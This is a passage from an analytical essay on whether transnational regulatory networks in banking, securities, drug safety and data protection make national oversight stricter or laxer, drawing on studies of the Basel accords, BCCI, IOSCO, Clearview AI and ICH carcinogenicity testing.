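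Bank capital is a difficult case for the claim that networks change little. In Verdier's account, the first Basel accord did raise capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. Banks then gradually got national regulators to apply it more loosely, and the Basel Committee could do almost nothing about it. But the Committee had been no better able to punish anyone when capital levels rose. The members may have made a real gain and then lost only part of it. Later negotiations did involve the distributive conflicts that Verdier describes. *The Comparative Political Economy of Basel III in Europe* (Howarth and Quaglia, 2016) examined why regulators in Germany, Britain and France, three neighbouring countries with advanced banking systems, wanted different things from Basel III.

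*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, defends networks against Verdier's criticism. It objects to holding them to a standard of perfect compliance that treaties do not meet either. It argues that broad institutions such as the United Nations have often become slow and inactive because they signed up so many states. It also argues that coordination is not second-rate, since people sign any contract because both sides expect to benefit, and that specialised regulators may notice chances to cooperate that diplomats at a summit would miss. But it concedes that the Basel Committee was nearly silent in the financial crisis, while the G20 took the lead, and it gives networks "two cheers, rather than three".

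Comparing networks with treaties is useful to a government choosing between them. It is less useful for judging whether membership makes a regulator harder to weaken, because for most regulators the alternative to a network is no agreement at all. The point about coordination is more relevant to that question. If a regulator loses cases because the evidence is abroad, an arrangement that suits everyone can strengthen the regulator without forcing anyone to do anything.

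### Large markets and pressure at home

Some standards hold even if networks cannot enforce them, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that market size explains why. The United States and the European Union can offer or refuse access to customers that foreign firms need. When both want the same rule, other countries mostly adopt it, and a network helps work out the details. When they disagree, rival standards persist, or governments sign a common text that hardly anyone enforces.

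Beth Simmons had made a related argument about finance in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), with the United States and the United Kingdom as the dominant centres. She argued that the outcome depends on whether other countries have reasons to copy the dominant centres' rules, and on whether those centres suffer harm in the process. If other countries benefit from copying a rule, market forces can spread it without much help from a network. If they don't benefit and the dominant centres are harmed, those centres have a reason to apply political pressure, as they did to the offshore centres.

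A large market gives a government little leverage unless its regulator has the legal power and the staff to keep a foreign firm out. Lall also doubts that American power explains Basel II, which favoured large international banks whatever their nationality. Members of Congress criticised US regulators for putting the country's regional banks at a disadvantage. This counts against the idea that the United States wrote the rules to benefit American banks as a whole, but less against Drezner, who could reply that Basel II would have achieved little anywhere if the United States had rejected it.

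Drezner's argument does not explain why a powerful regulator would want a strict international rule. David Singer, in *Capital Rules* (2004), looked for the reason in domestic politics. Legislators want banks to be safe, but they also want them to prosper. After a series of bank failures, they may demand tighter rules just as foreign competition is growing. Tightening alone would then put domestic banks at a disadvantage, the problem Dell'Ariccia and Marquez described. An international standard removes that disadvantage by binding foreign competitors too. Regulators who are not under this pressure have less reason to want a common rule, and some resist one. The first Basel accord fits this argument because, according to Lall, US regulators wanted it partly to defend American banks against Japanese competition.

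Singer gives some support to both optimists and sceptics. The demand for strict rules comes from within a country, so it should fade when legislators lose interest, whatever the network does. But US regulators might have tightened less if they had been unable to bind the Japanese, and if so, the network made American rules stricter.

### Four questions for the evidence

Sharing information may not lead regulators to bring more cases or act sooner, although optimists expect it to. Holthausen and Rønde's model implies that the effect depends on whether the regulator with the information wants the same outcome as the one that needs it. If Acharya is right, a forgiving supervisor may know all about a failing bank and still leave it open. Requests that go against the answering regulator's interests are therefore a better test than routine ones.

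In the optimists' models, members of a network can agree on a standard stricter than any of them would have chosen alone. If large banks dominate the drafting, the standard should end up near the level they find acceptable, and some strict regulators may loosen their rules to match it. If networks have little force, the standard should stay close to what most members already do or to what the largest markets prefer.

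Most networks cannot bind their members, so optimists rely on the disapproval of colleagues and the threat of exclusion to restrain a lenient one. Verdier doubts that these will be enough when a member gains from leniency. In Acharya's model, the strict members may end up following the lenient one. Holthausen and Rønde's result suggests that a central body with the power to decide could do better even if it knew less about the case. If so, the few networks that can bind their members should get different results from the rest.

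A network may be unable to restrain a large member. Optimists expect officials to cite their international commitments when their own government wants weaker rules, but Drezner's argument implies that a government with a large market can ignore those commitments. Smaller countries may then relax their rules to avoid losing business. The rules that the largest members adopt at home are better evidence of restraint than public statements of unity. All the Basel Committee's members, including the American ones, recently called for countries to implement Basel III "in full and consistently", but the finance magazine The Asset reported that they were divided.

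## Does sharing information lead to more enforcement?

In July 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had committed vast fraud and lost billions of dollars. Because of the way BCCI was structured, nobody supervised the whole bank. The holding company and one of its main subsidiaries were legally based in Luxembourg but did no banking there, so Luxembourg did not oversee the group's worldwide business. Another part was based in the Cayman Islands, which did not regulate the banks it licensed. The managers worked in London, but the Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank. Two firms split the auditing. According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on the affair, no regulator could see all of BCCI's operations, and none thought the bank was mainly its responsibility.

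BCCI's supervisors already had a forum for talking to one another. In 1988 British, Luxembourg, Spanish and Swiss supervisors had set up a "college" to coordinate their oversight of the bank, and the press knew about it by 1989 (Hansard, 1991). In early 1990 BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England about heavy loan losses and signs of fraud. The Bank of England tried to keep BCCI alive, with the government of Abu Dhabi, its main shareholder, guaranteeing the losses. When the Federal Reserve asked about BCCI's loans against the shares of First American, a US bank that BCCI secretly owned, the Bank of England withheld what it knew because a leak could have started a run on BCCI. The Senate report estimates that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

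The request went against the answering regulator's interests, and Holthausen and Rønde's model predicts that such requests will get poor answers. The Federal Reserve also put its own country first. Even after it understood the fraud, it did not press for BCCI to close worldwide, partly because it needed about $190 million from Abu Dhabi to support First American. The Bank of England changed course in June 1991, when the auditors reported that they could not tell how far the fraud extended and a Manhattan prosecutor, Robert Morgenthau, was close to indicting the bank. An official British inquiry, quoted in The Independent, later found that the decision to close BCCI "commanded very wide assent among other supervisory authorities". The supervisors were able to agree once the evidence was known, but a criminal case had done much to uncover it.

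The network responded by giving host regulators more control over which banks they admitted. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) said that a capable home regulator should supervise each international bank's worldwide business, that home and host regulators should both consent before a bank opens abroad, and that the home regulator should be able to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. If a host regulator found that a bank did not meet these standards, it could restrict the bank or keep it out. But the Committee set no standard for what supervisors must tell one another. It concluded that this "cannot, at this time, be usefully expressed in minimum standards", and asked only for best efforts.

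A host regulator can refuse a licence even if the home regulator is not candid. The rule also gives governments a reason not to weaken oversight, since a country that runs down its bank supervisor may have its banks shut out of other countries. It is less clear how often hosts used this power. They judged for themselves whether a home regulator was capable, and could still admit a poorly supervised bank if they supervised its local offices themselves. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. The Basel Committee's *The Supervision* (1996), written with a group of offshore supervisors, made 29 recommendations for overcoming obstacles to supervising banks across borders.

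### What cooperation does to banks

*The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on bank supervisors. It covers 93 countries from 1995 to 2013. Of the 4,278 pairs of countries, 522 (about 12%) had some form of supervisory agreement by 2013. The loosest agreements were memorandums on sharing information and inspecting banks, and the closest created a common supervisor. The paper tests whether 197 banks with foreign subsidiaries became safer as agreements covered more of their business.

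The study gives each bank a yearly cooperation score, which is the share of its foreign subsidiaries' assets in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with the bank's home supervisor. The average score was 0.6, meaning 60% of those assets were in such countries. Two banks from the same country can have very different scores, because one may own subsidiaries in Poland and the other in Peru. The study compares each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between strict and lax countries and so addresses part of the selection problem.

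The measure of safety is the Z-score, which shows how far a bank is from insolvency. It adds the bank's return on assets to its equity as a share of assets, then divides the sum by how much the return varies from year to year. Suppose a bank has a 1% return on assets, equity worth 8% of assets, and returns with a standard deviation of 1.5%. Its Z-score is 9 divided by 1.5, or 6. Returns would have to fall six standard deviations below their usual level to wipe out the equity. If the bank made steadier loans and the standard deviation fell to 1.2%, its Z-score would rise to 7.5.

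In the working version of their paper, Beck and colleagues found that one standard deviation more cooperation, or about 45 points on a 100-point scale, went with a 24% higher Z-score. The figure was 53% among the smaller half of the banks, and there was no detectable effect among the larger half. Within the smaller half, only banks with a large share of their assets abroad improved. The improvement came from steadier profits, with no detectable change in capital or profitability. This makes sense if cooperation helps by giving supervisors information, because any supervisor can read a bank's capital ratio in its accounts, but it is much harder to judge from abroad how risky a subsidiary's loans are.

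Cooperation and bank safety could go together for other reasons. Supervisors may sign an agreement because a bank is in trouble, or a bank may move its business in response to an agreement. To deal with this, the study used similarity in UN General Assembly voting as an instrument, meaning something that affects cooperation but should have no other connection with bank safety. A "yes" counts as 1, an abstention as 0 and a "no" as −1, and the similarity between two countries is 1 minus the average gap between their votes. If they oppose each other outright on 10 of 100 resolutions, and one abstains while the other votes yes on another 20, the gaps add up to 40 and the similarity is 0.6. Countries that voted alike were more likely to have supervisors who cooperated, and banks have hardly any influence on UN votes.

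The study used this similarity to predict when each pair of countries would cooperate, and applied the predictions to each bank's subsidiaries as they stood at the start of the period. For the smaller banks, predicted cooperation was also associated with higher Z-scores, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimate was larger than the one from the simple comparison, which suggests that troubled banks prompt supervisors to cooperate. One weakness of the instrument is that countries that vote alike at the UN are often alike in other ways. Members of the European Union, for example, were also adopting common banking laws in those years. The paper acknowledges that it has no conclusive evidence of cause.

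Cooperation was associated with a larger improvement in bank safety where supervisors had stronger powers to intervene, especially in the home country, and where licensed outside auditors had to check banks' accounts. So information seems to help supervisors who can act on it, but not to make up for a lack of power. If a government strips its supervisor of powers, the supervisor's agreements with other supervisors will probably do less good. The study cannot test this directly, because Z-scores measure the safety of banks rather than changes in supervisors' powers. No pair of countries in the data stopped cooperating once they had started. That might mean agreements are hard to abandon, but a government that wants weaker oversight can keep the agreement and tell its supervisor to do less.

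### Risk that moves to countries outside an agreement

The lack of any effect on large banks weakens the case for optimism, because these banks do the most damage when they fail. *Incomplete coverage in supervisory cooperation and cooperation externalities*, by Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, offers an explanation. Supervisors sign agreements country by country, but a large bank may operate in a dozen countries. The 254 agreements in the study covered, on average, only 41% of the operations of the banking groups based in the participating countries. When supervisors watch a group's lending more closely in some countries, the group can lend more in the others.

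The paper illustrates its measure with the Royal Bank of Scotland, which had subsidiaries in nine countries. The score for the Argentine subsidiary is the share of the bank's assets in its other host countries that was in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with Britain. In 2008 only Mexico had one, and the score was 0.1%. In 2009 Britain signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania, and the score rose to 93%. None of these agreements involved Argentina, but if they made risky lending harder elsewhere, the bank had more reason to do it in Argentina.

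To find out whether banks did this, Beck and colleagues compared subsidiaries in the same country whose parent banks also shared a home country. Suppose two British banks each own a subsidiary in Argentina, and one of them also has a large business in Ireland. An agreement between Britain and Ireland affects that bank much more than the other, while an Argentine boom or a change in British law affects both. A one-standard-deviation increase in how much of a bank's business elsewhere was covered by agreements was associated with 20% more lending by the subsidiary, or about $1.3 billion for an average subsidiary. Lending fell in subsidiaries whose own supervisors had signed an agreement with the home country, although Beck and colleagues are less confident about that estimate.

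More lending does not necessarily mean more risk. The subsidiaries relied more on debt and earned lower returns on equity, so they had less protection against losses. But they did not set aside significantly more money for bad loans, and their returns did not become more volatile. The clearest sign that banks were moving risk comes from large loans that several banks make together. As coverage elsewhere increased, banking groups became more likely to make these loans through a subsidiary outside the agreements, especially to riskier borrowers.

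An agreement can therefore make its members safer partly by shifting risk to countries that did not sign it. Supervisors in those countries then have more risk to watch, even if their rules, staff and independence are unchanged. The shift was smaller where the local supervisor was stricter or had its own agreements with the group's other supervisors. This gives the countries left out a reason to join. The authors regard some of the resulting agreements as wasteful because they only push risk back across the border. They want supervisors to consult the other countries where their banks operate before signing an agreement. They estimate that the chance to shift risk to others makes two countries 11 percentage points more likely to cooperate.

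### Securities regulators and foreign companies

Enforcement is easier to measure in securities markets, because regulators there bring public cases. In *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* (2020), the accounting scholar Roger Silvers studied how the SEC used IOSCO's multilateral information-sharing agreement. Silvers followed 1,652 foreign companies, from 59 countries, listed in the United States from 1995 to 2010. Regulators in 38 of those countries applied to join the agreement at different times during that period, so Silvers could compare companies before and after their home regulator applied, and with companies whose regulators had not yet applied.

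The SEC acted against 0.63% of companies in an average year before the home regulator applied and 1.92% afterwards, about three times as many. Part of that increase would have happened anyway. The SEC brought 28 of these cases in the seven years to 2001 and 145 in the nine years from 2002. The later period began with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed after a series of accounting scandals, and the SEC's budget also grew during it. When Silvers allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every company in the same year, the odds of an SEC case were about 2.2 times as high after the application as before, so a doubling is a safer estimate than a tripling.

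Silvers argues that the agreement was close to an outside shock. Governments pushed for it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to cut off money for terrorism, not out of any particular wish to police foreign companies. That explains why the agreement exists, but not why Germany signed in 2003 and Switzerland in 2010. Many countries had to change their bank secrecy laws first, perhaps as part of a wider clean-up of their markets. Silvers replies that such a clean-up should have left the SEC with less need to act, making the effect look smaller than it was. He also found similar increases among countries that joined early and late. This is useful evidence, since some late signatories probably joined only because IOSCO threatened their voting rights.

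A test using share prices is less open to this objection. Dealers offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one. They widen this gap, called the spread, when they fear the other side knows something they don't, as an insider would. Silvers found that once the home and host regulators had both joined the agreement, spreads on shares traded outside a company's home country narrowed by 25% to 35% compared with purely domestic shares in the same market at the same time. A general reform would have affected the domestic shares too. The size of the effect depends on the method. It was 18% to 25% in an earlier version of the study, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Influence of Cross-Border Cooperation on Equity Market Liquidity*.

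The enforcement test counts a regulator's actions, but a wider reform in the home country could explain part of the result. The spread test accounts for such reforms, but it measures the expectations of traders, who may expect more enforcement than regulators deliver. Together, the two tests make a good case that the agreement helped regulators reach companies whose records and managers were abroad.

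Neither test shows that the companies' home regulators became stricter. The SEC was already an active regulator, and the agreement gave it better evidence. The home regulators may have brought more cases themselves or left the work to the SEC. The closest evidence is the earlier version's finding that spreads on purely domestic shares narrowed by 7% to 13% when a country joined. That could reflect laws passed to qualify for membership or other reforms made at the same time. It is hard to separate the two because the same market has no similar group of shares to compare with the domestic ones.

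The agreement does make it harder for a government to protect a favoured company by telling its own regulator not to investigate. If the company's shares also trade in New York, the SEC can request the records and bring its own case. To withhold them, the home regulator would have to refuse or stall, and other members would notice if it did so repeatedly. Companies that list only at home don't face this scrutiny from abroad.

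Membership may also give investors and companies a reason to defend the agreement. In a second paper, *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*, Silvers found that investment in shares between two countries rose by 11% once their regulators were linked, compared with similar pairs whose regulators were not. A government that withdrew might lose some of that investment. But the paper studies countries joining, and investment might not fall if a regulator later became less helpful.

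### Why the multilateral agreement did more than bilateral ones

Securities regulators had been signing bilateral agreements since the 1980s. In a blog post about an early version of *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes*, Silvers reported that these agreements had made no discernible difference to the SEC's enforcement. He concluded that a network gives regulators stronger reasons to cooperate than separate agreements do.

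Many early bilateral agreements admitted that neither side had the legal power to share information, and expressed the hope of getting it later. IOSCO rules this out for its multilateral agreement by checking applicants' legal powers. A signatory that breaks its promise also harms its standing with more than a hundred regulators, rather than with a single partner. The International Monetary Fund also considers membership when it assesses a country's financial system. Regulators can use this pressure to argue at home for legal changes they already wanted.

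The published results are less favourable to the multilateral agreement than the blog post suggests. A single bilateral agreement with the SEC still made no detectable difference. But companies from countries that had signed a second bilateral agreement had about three times the odds of facing an SEC case, roughly the same effect as the multilateral agreement had in the same test. Perhaps the second agreements corrected faults in the first, or perhaps the SEC renegotiated mainly with countries where it already had many cases. Few regulators signed new bilateral agreements with the SEC during the study, so the results for these agreements mostly compare different countries, which brings back the selection problem. The evidence suggests that an agreement works when its members have the legal power to keep it, but does not show how much the number of members adds.

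A large network has a drawback like the one Beck and colleagues found in banking. In a 2021 letter to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, Silvers warned that the more countries cooperate, the more a firm gains by moving to one that does not. He suggested that supervisors list the countries whose oversight they trust, and let banks use important outside suppliers only if the suppliers are based in those countries and keep their data there. As with the 1992 Basel standards, regulators would rely on their control over access to a market, and a country that weakened its oversight could lose its place on the list.

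### Factory inspections and drug warnings

Under an agreement that took effect in November 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its EU counterparts can use one another's inspections of drug factories instead of sending their own staff. The FDA first assessed whether each national inspectorate was capable, and it had accepted all of them by July 2019. Either side can still do its own inspections. The agreement was meant to free inspectors for factories elsewhere, particularly in India and China, which make many of the ingredients in Western medicines.

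Reliance makes oversight stricter only if regulators use the time they save for other inspections. A finance ministry could instead use the saving to justify cutting inspectors. But a government that let its inspectorate decline would risk losing its partners' acceptance, and its drug makers would then face duplicate inspections again. Comparing inspections before and after the agreement would not show which effect is larger, because the Covid-19 pandemic halted most of the FDA's foreign inspections less than a year after the agency accepted the last EU inspectorate.

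Drug safety warnings show more clearly what regulators do with similar information. Cooperation should be easy here, because a side effect found in Canada is likely to occur in Britain too, and regulators have little reason to hide it from one another. *Comparative Analysis of Medicines Safety Advisories* (Perry, Bhasale and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,441 warnings that regulators in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States issued from 2007 to 2016. The warnings covered 680 combinations of a drug and a risk. In *Little Consistency Among Leading Nations Regarding Drug Safety Warnings*, an interview about the study, the researchers said that in less than 10% of cases, every regulator with the drug on its market had warned about the risk. A team member gave a figure of 7% in The Conversation's *Drug safety*, probably because that figure counts only the cases in which all four countries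 issued a warning.

The regulators also differed in how often they warned about drugs approved in their own countries. The British regulator issued a warning in 52% of cases, the Canadian in 50%, the American in 41% and the Australian in 30% (Brennan, 2019, *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory*). The British regulator was not necessarily the strictest, because the others may have changed a drug's label or restricted its use instead of issuing a public warning. A regulator also has less need to warn about a drug that few people in its country take.

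Closer ties do not remove these differences. EU regulators share a medicines agency and much of their law, but Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*, found that these regulators also disagreed about when to warn. The study looked at 95 letters to doctors and drug withdrawals in four EU countries. All four regulators acted in only 20 of these cases, and in 16 cases only one did. Depending on the pair, any two regulators agreed between 33% and 73% of the time.

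None of these studies compares regulators before and after they joined a network, so sharing may have led to some additional warnings. But the studies do show that regulators who can learn of the same danger do not usually give the public the same warning. An informed regulator can still choose to do nothing, and counts of warnings don't show whether its reason was scientific judgement, lack of staff or pressure from a drug company.

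Smaller regulators may depend heavily on what others publish. Pérez-Salazar, Yataco-Camarena and Rodríguez-Tanta (2026), in *Characterization of the safety notes of pharmaceutical products*, studied 153 notices about side effects that the regulators of Peru and Chile issued from 2014 to 2023, and found that both relied mainly on FDA alerts. These alerts are public, so neither regulator needed a confidential network to use them. Warnings from one large regulator therefore protect patients in other countries. But if an American government told the FDA to publish less, Peru and Chile might issue fewer warnings even though neither had weakened its own rules.

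### Clearview AI

Data protection regulators had plenty of information about Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold police forces a tool for identifying people by their faces. Canada's federal privacy commissioner investigated the company with three provincial commissioners, and the British and Australian regulators opened a joint investigation in 2020. Both investigations found that Clearview had broken the law.

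A joint investigation gave the Australian and British regulators the same facts about Clearview, and they reached similar findings but imposed different penalties. In 2021 the Australian regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' images and to delete those it had. The British regulator fined it about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine the next year because it found that British data protection law did not cover a service for foreign police forces. In October 2025 a higher tribunal overturned that ruling and sent the case back. Sharing facts could not settle whether British law covered Clearview's service.

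The Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities fined Clearview a total of €90.5 million between 2022 and 2024. The company had no office in the EU and denied that EU law applied to it. In 2023 the French authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the original order. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in 2024, it said the earlier penalties did not seem to have changed the company's behaviour and that it was considering whether the directors could be personally liable. By late 2025 none of the four authorities was known to have collected its money.

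The Clearview investigations produced plenty of enforcement in the form of cases and fines, but they did much less to change what the company does. IOSCO's agreement helps a regulator obtain evidence from abroad, but the European authorities already had enough evidence. They needed someone with power over the company to make it pay, and the company was in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. One of the firmer limits on Clearview's business came in 2022, when it settled a lawsuit under Illinois's law on biometric data by agreeing not to sell its database of faces to most private businesses anywhere in the United States.

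## Do shared standards settle at a strict or a lax level?

Many countries once had no law against insider trading (dealing in shares on confidential information), so a trader could legally do in one market what was a crime in another. The same kind of legal gap helped Clearview in the United States.

Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, studied how insider-trading rules spread, using data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. (This is David Bach, not the Bach who studied German and Dutch agencies.) They found that direct ties to powerful regulators made a country more likely to adopt the rules, while IOSCO membership made it more likely to enforce them once adopted.

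A country adopts a ban when its legislature passes one, and enforces it when somebody brings a case. Governments can easily adopt a ban without enforcing it, because a new law pleases foreign investors and imposes little burden until an agency uses it. This may be why the two connections had different effects. A powerful regulator such as the SEC can ask for a law and see whether it has passed, but it cannot easily tell from abroad whether the local agency is investigating anyone. IOSCO puts that agency's officials in regular contact with people who run such investigations.

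The IOSCO result supports the optimistic view because it concerns enforcement, where leniency is hard to see. But countries that join IOSCO may already intend to police their markets, which could explain some of the result. Starting to enforce a new insider trading law is also a low bar, since a country with no rule and no cases could hardly have become laxer. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when regulators who are already strict agree on a common rule.

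### Capital rules that banks calculate for themselves

The first Basel accord, in 1988, set a common minimum for bank capital of 8% of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted by a fixed percentage for its type. An ordinary company loan counted in full and a typical home mortgage at half, so a bank that had lent $200,000 on a home counted $100,000 and had to hold at least $8,000 against it. Countries whose rules fell below the minimum had to tighten them.

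The fixed weights were crude because a loan to a sound company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one, which gave banks a reason to prefer the shaky one and its higher interest rate. Basel II was meant to fix this by letting banks use their own models. A bank would estimate how likely the borrower was to default and how much of the money it would then lose, and put those figures into the Basel Committee's formula.

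American regulators tested the new method on 26 institutions before adopting it. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) reports that required capital would have fallen by 15.5% overall and by 26% or more at half the institutions. Requirements would have risen by 66% for credit cards but fallen by 61% for ordinary mortgages and 74% for home equity loans.

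The study's mortgage figures show how a rule can become more detailed and less demanding at the same time. On average, the banks' estimates gave a mortgage a weight of 21.6%, so a $200,000 loan would need about $3,460 in capital and reserves. A quarter of the banks had an average weight of 8.4% or less, so the same loan would need at most $1,344. Another quarter had an average of 24% or more, so it would need at least $3,840. All the banks used the same formula, and the agencies concluded that the spread was due more to differences in data and methods than to differences in the mix of loans. In 2005 testimony, the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, described large differences in capital for what looked like identical risks.

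The banks also made their estimates when few borrowers were defaulting, so their data made lending look safe. A model can describe the recent past accurately and still set capital requirements too low for a recession. Home lending, where the requirements fell furthest, produced some of American banks' heaviest losses from 2007 onward.

The study relied on banks' unfinished systems, which may have made Basel II's reduction in capital look larger or smaller than it would have been in practice, and the agencies could not tell which. The study also left out the leverage ratio, a separate American rule that limits a bank's borrowing however safe its assets appear. A later Basel Committee exercise estimated that capital would fall by an average of 6.8% for large banks in the Group of Ten, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade paper.

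According to the FDIC, all the American agencies found the results unacceptable, and in September 2005 they announced that they were revising their plans. They also began to amend the older rules for all other banks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Basel Accords* explains that this was partly to protect smaller banks from competitors whose requirements were about to fall. A concession to perhaps 20 large banks had given regulators a reason to reconsider the rules for thousands of others. The United States could still limit the fall in requirements by keeping its leverage ratio, because the Basel standard was a minimum. A country without such a rule would have had less protection from the banks' own estimates.

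### Who writes the rules for testing medicines

Drug regulators also agree on standards through a network, the ICH, but its members include the industry. Hiroshi Onodera of Japan's medicines agency outlined the process in a talk summarised in *Regulatory science*. A proposal starts as a concept paper, which goes to the ICH's governing body. If that body accepts it, a working group of experts drafts a guideline by scientific consensus. Regulators then publish the draft for comment in their own countries, and the ICH finalises the text for them to adopt.

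In the 1990s the drug makers' international federation also provided the secretariat, while patients' and consumers' groups had no seat. These groups could comment on a draft only after the experts had agreed on it. The American consumer group Public Citizen commented on one such draft in its *HRG Comments on Draft Guideline On Testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (1996), with help from William Lijinsky, a specialist in cancer-causing chemicals. The group objected that the FDA already intended to adopt a guideline that was unacceptable as written.

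The draft concerned tests of whether a drug causes cancer. Clinical trials are too short to show this because cancers can take decades to appear, so companies give the drug to rodents for 18 to 24 months, which is most of their lives. These tests matter most for substances that promote tumours without damaging DNA, since quick laboratory tests on cells miss those.

The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed studied the ICH's work on these tests through documents and interviews. In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), they concluded that the ICH was speeding up drug development at the expense of safety standards, and they suspected it of turning lenient past practices into official science. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, they argued that regulators and companies used talk of innovation to justify looser toxicology standards,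 as if patients would gain from any rule that brought more new drugs.

### The compromise over the mouse test

The details come from *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012), which draws on 53 interviews. By the late 1970s, regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan all required long-term tests in both rats and mice, so there was nothing left to harmonise. But industry and the European and Japanese regulators wanted to drop the mouse test, and the Europeans argued that tumours in mice were a poor guide to the risk to people. The FDA refused, because a substance that causes cancer in two species is more likely to cause it in a third.

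In 1997 the parties compromised by letting companies replace the long mouse test with a six-month test in mice genetically engineered to develop tumours quickly. Nobody had yet shown that these mice could reliably identify substances that cause cancer in people.

The industry then organised the research to find out. Some 30 companies provided the core funding for a $35 million programme, and all nine members of its steering committee came from industry. The programme tested 21 substances, six of which were known to cause cancer in humans. That mix suited companies, which mainly feared a test that would raise false alarms about good drugs. A regulator worried about missing a dangerous drug would have wanted more known carcinogens, and a former senior FDA scientist told the researchers that regulators would have chosen different substances.

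Tests on the engineered mice mostly avoided false alarms, which had worried industry. They were correct every time for substances that cause cancer in neither people nor rodents, and 82% of the time for those that cause it only in rodents. For the six human carcinogens, 17 of 32 tests (53%) were correct, nine missed the danger and six were unclear. A British expert committee concluded that none of the engineered mice could replace the long mouse test, but the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) continued to accept them.

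The 53% figure makes the new rule look worse than it was, because companies still had to do the long test in rats. Abraham and Ballinger report that US government scientists got better results from combining an engineered-mouse test with a rat study than from the mouse test alone. It would be fairer to compare that combination with the old pair of long tests. But the rat study offers less protection if companies can use negative mouse results to dismiss positive rat results, as some did. By the mid-2000s, 16 of the 17 tests that the FDA had received in the most popular type of engineered mouse were negative, and most of those 16 drugs had tested positive both in rats and in laboratory tests for DNA damage.

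Regulators then asked for bigger tests, with 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15. If a drug gives tumours to one in ten treated mice, a group of 15 has about a 21% chance of showing no tumours, and a group of 25 about 7%. With 50 animals, the number in the old long-term tests, the chance is about 0.5%. The engineered mice are supposed to make up for their smaller numbers by developing tumours more readily, but the run of negative results made regulators doubt that they did.

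Abraham and Ballinger see this as partial capture of the regulators, followed by a recovery once their scientific reputation was at risk. They consider the FDA less captured than its European counterparts. Membership probably made the FDA more lenient, since it had wanted to keep both long tests. Its resistance may also have made Europe stricter, because the European regulators had been ready to give up testing in a second species altogether. Compared with what each side wanted, the same compromise could have weakened oversight in the United States and strengthened it in Europe.

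### The scientific case for fewer animal tests

Dropping a test lowers safety only if the test gave regulators useful information. Many toxicologists doubt that the long rodent studies provide it. *Prediction of the Carcinogenic Potential of Human Pharmaceuticals* argues that too many substances produce tumours in rats because the animals receive very high doses for so long. A false alarm can keep a useful drug from patients, which also harms public health, although Abraham and his colleagues give this little weight. The tests are also expensive and use many animals. Laan (2023), in *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity*, considers it part of the ICH's mission to ask whether companies could do fewer of them without endangering people.

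In 2022 the ICH went further and let companies argue that even the rat study was unnecessary for a particular drug. Under this "weight of evidence" approach, a company sets out what it already knows, such as whether the drug disturbs hormones or caused suspicious changes in shorter animal studies. Regulators then decide whether two more years of testing would add anything.

The ICH prepared this change much more carefully than the one in 1997, when it changed the rule first and industry tested the replacement afterwards. This time, researchers first looked back at 182 compounds from 13 companies and at 76 substances that a World Health Organization agency lists as known or probable human carcinogens. From 2013 to 2020, the ICH then ran a study to see whether the other evidence could predict the result and value of a rat study. Regulators wrote their own report on the ICH study, *ICH S1 prospective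 evaluation study*.

Both changes still reduced what companies had to do, and optional shortcuts tend to become normal practice. In 2003 a quarter of the mouse studies that companies proposed to the FDA used engineered mice. *Rationale and Roadmap for Developing Panels of Hotspot Cancer Driver Gene Mutations* describes the rat study plus the six-month mouse study as the most common way of meeting the FDA's requirement over two decades. Lower testing requirements may well be right for many drugs, but a network that includes the companies paying for the tests will hear about unnecessary tests sooner than about missing ones.

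### Choosing a regulator inside the European Union

Companies can also influence how strictly regulators apply a shared standard if they can choose the regulator. For most innovative medicines, the EMA runs a single assessment for the whole EU, and its committee of national experts appoints the members who lead it. Companies have more choice with the many other products they license country by country, including a large share of generic drugs. The company picks one national agency to write the assessment, and the other countries where it wants to sell the drug are expected to accept that assessment unless they see a potential serious risk to public health.

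The agency earns fees for this work, and many agencies depend on fees for much of their income. Critics argue that agencies therefore compete for applications, and that an agency known for asking difficult questions will lose business. Companies would then be able to engage in regulatory arbitrage without moving any of their operations.

Agencies have an incentive to attract applicants, which they can do by being fast and predictable as well as by being lenient. A careless assessment is less useful to a company if other countries are likely to challenge it, since a dispute delays the launch. The system is most vulnerable when the other agencies lack the staff to read the assessment properly, because they will then accept whatever the leading agency wrote.

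### How often American and European regulators agree

The FDA and the EMA have worked closely together since 2003, through joint working groups and joint advice to companies. *A comparison of EMA and FDA decisions for new drug marketing applications* (2019), by officials of the two agencies, compared 107 applications that both agencies decided between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed on whether to approve the drug in 91% of cases at first, and in 98% after companies resubmitted or asked for another review.

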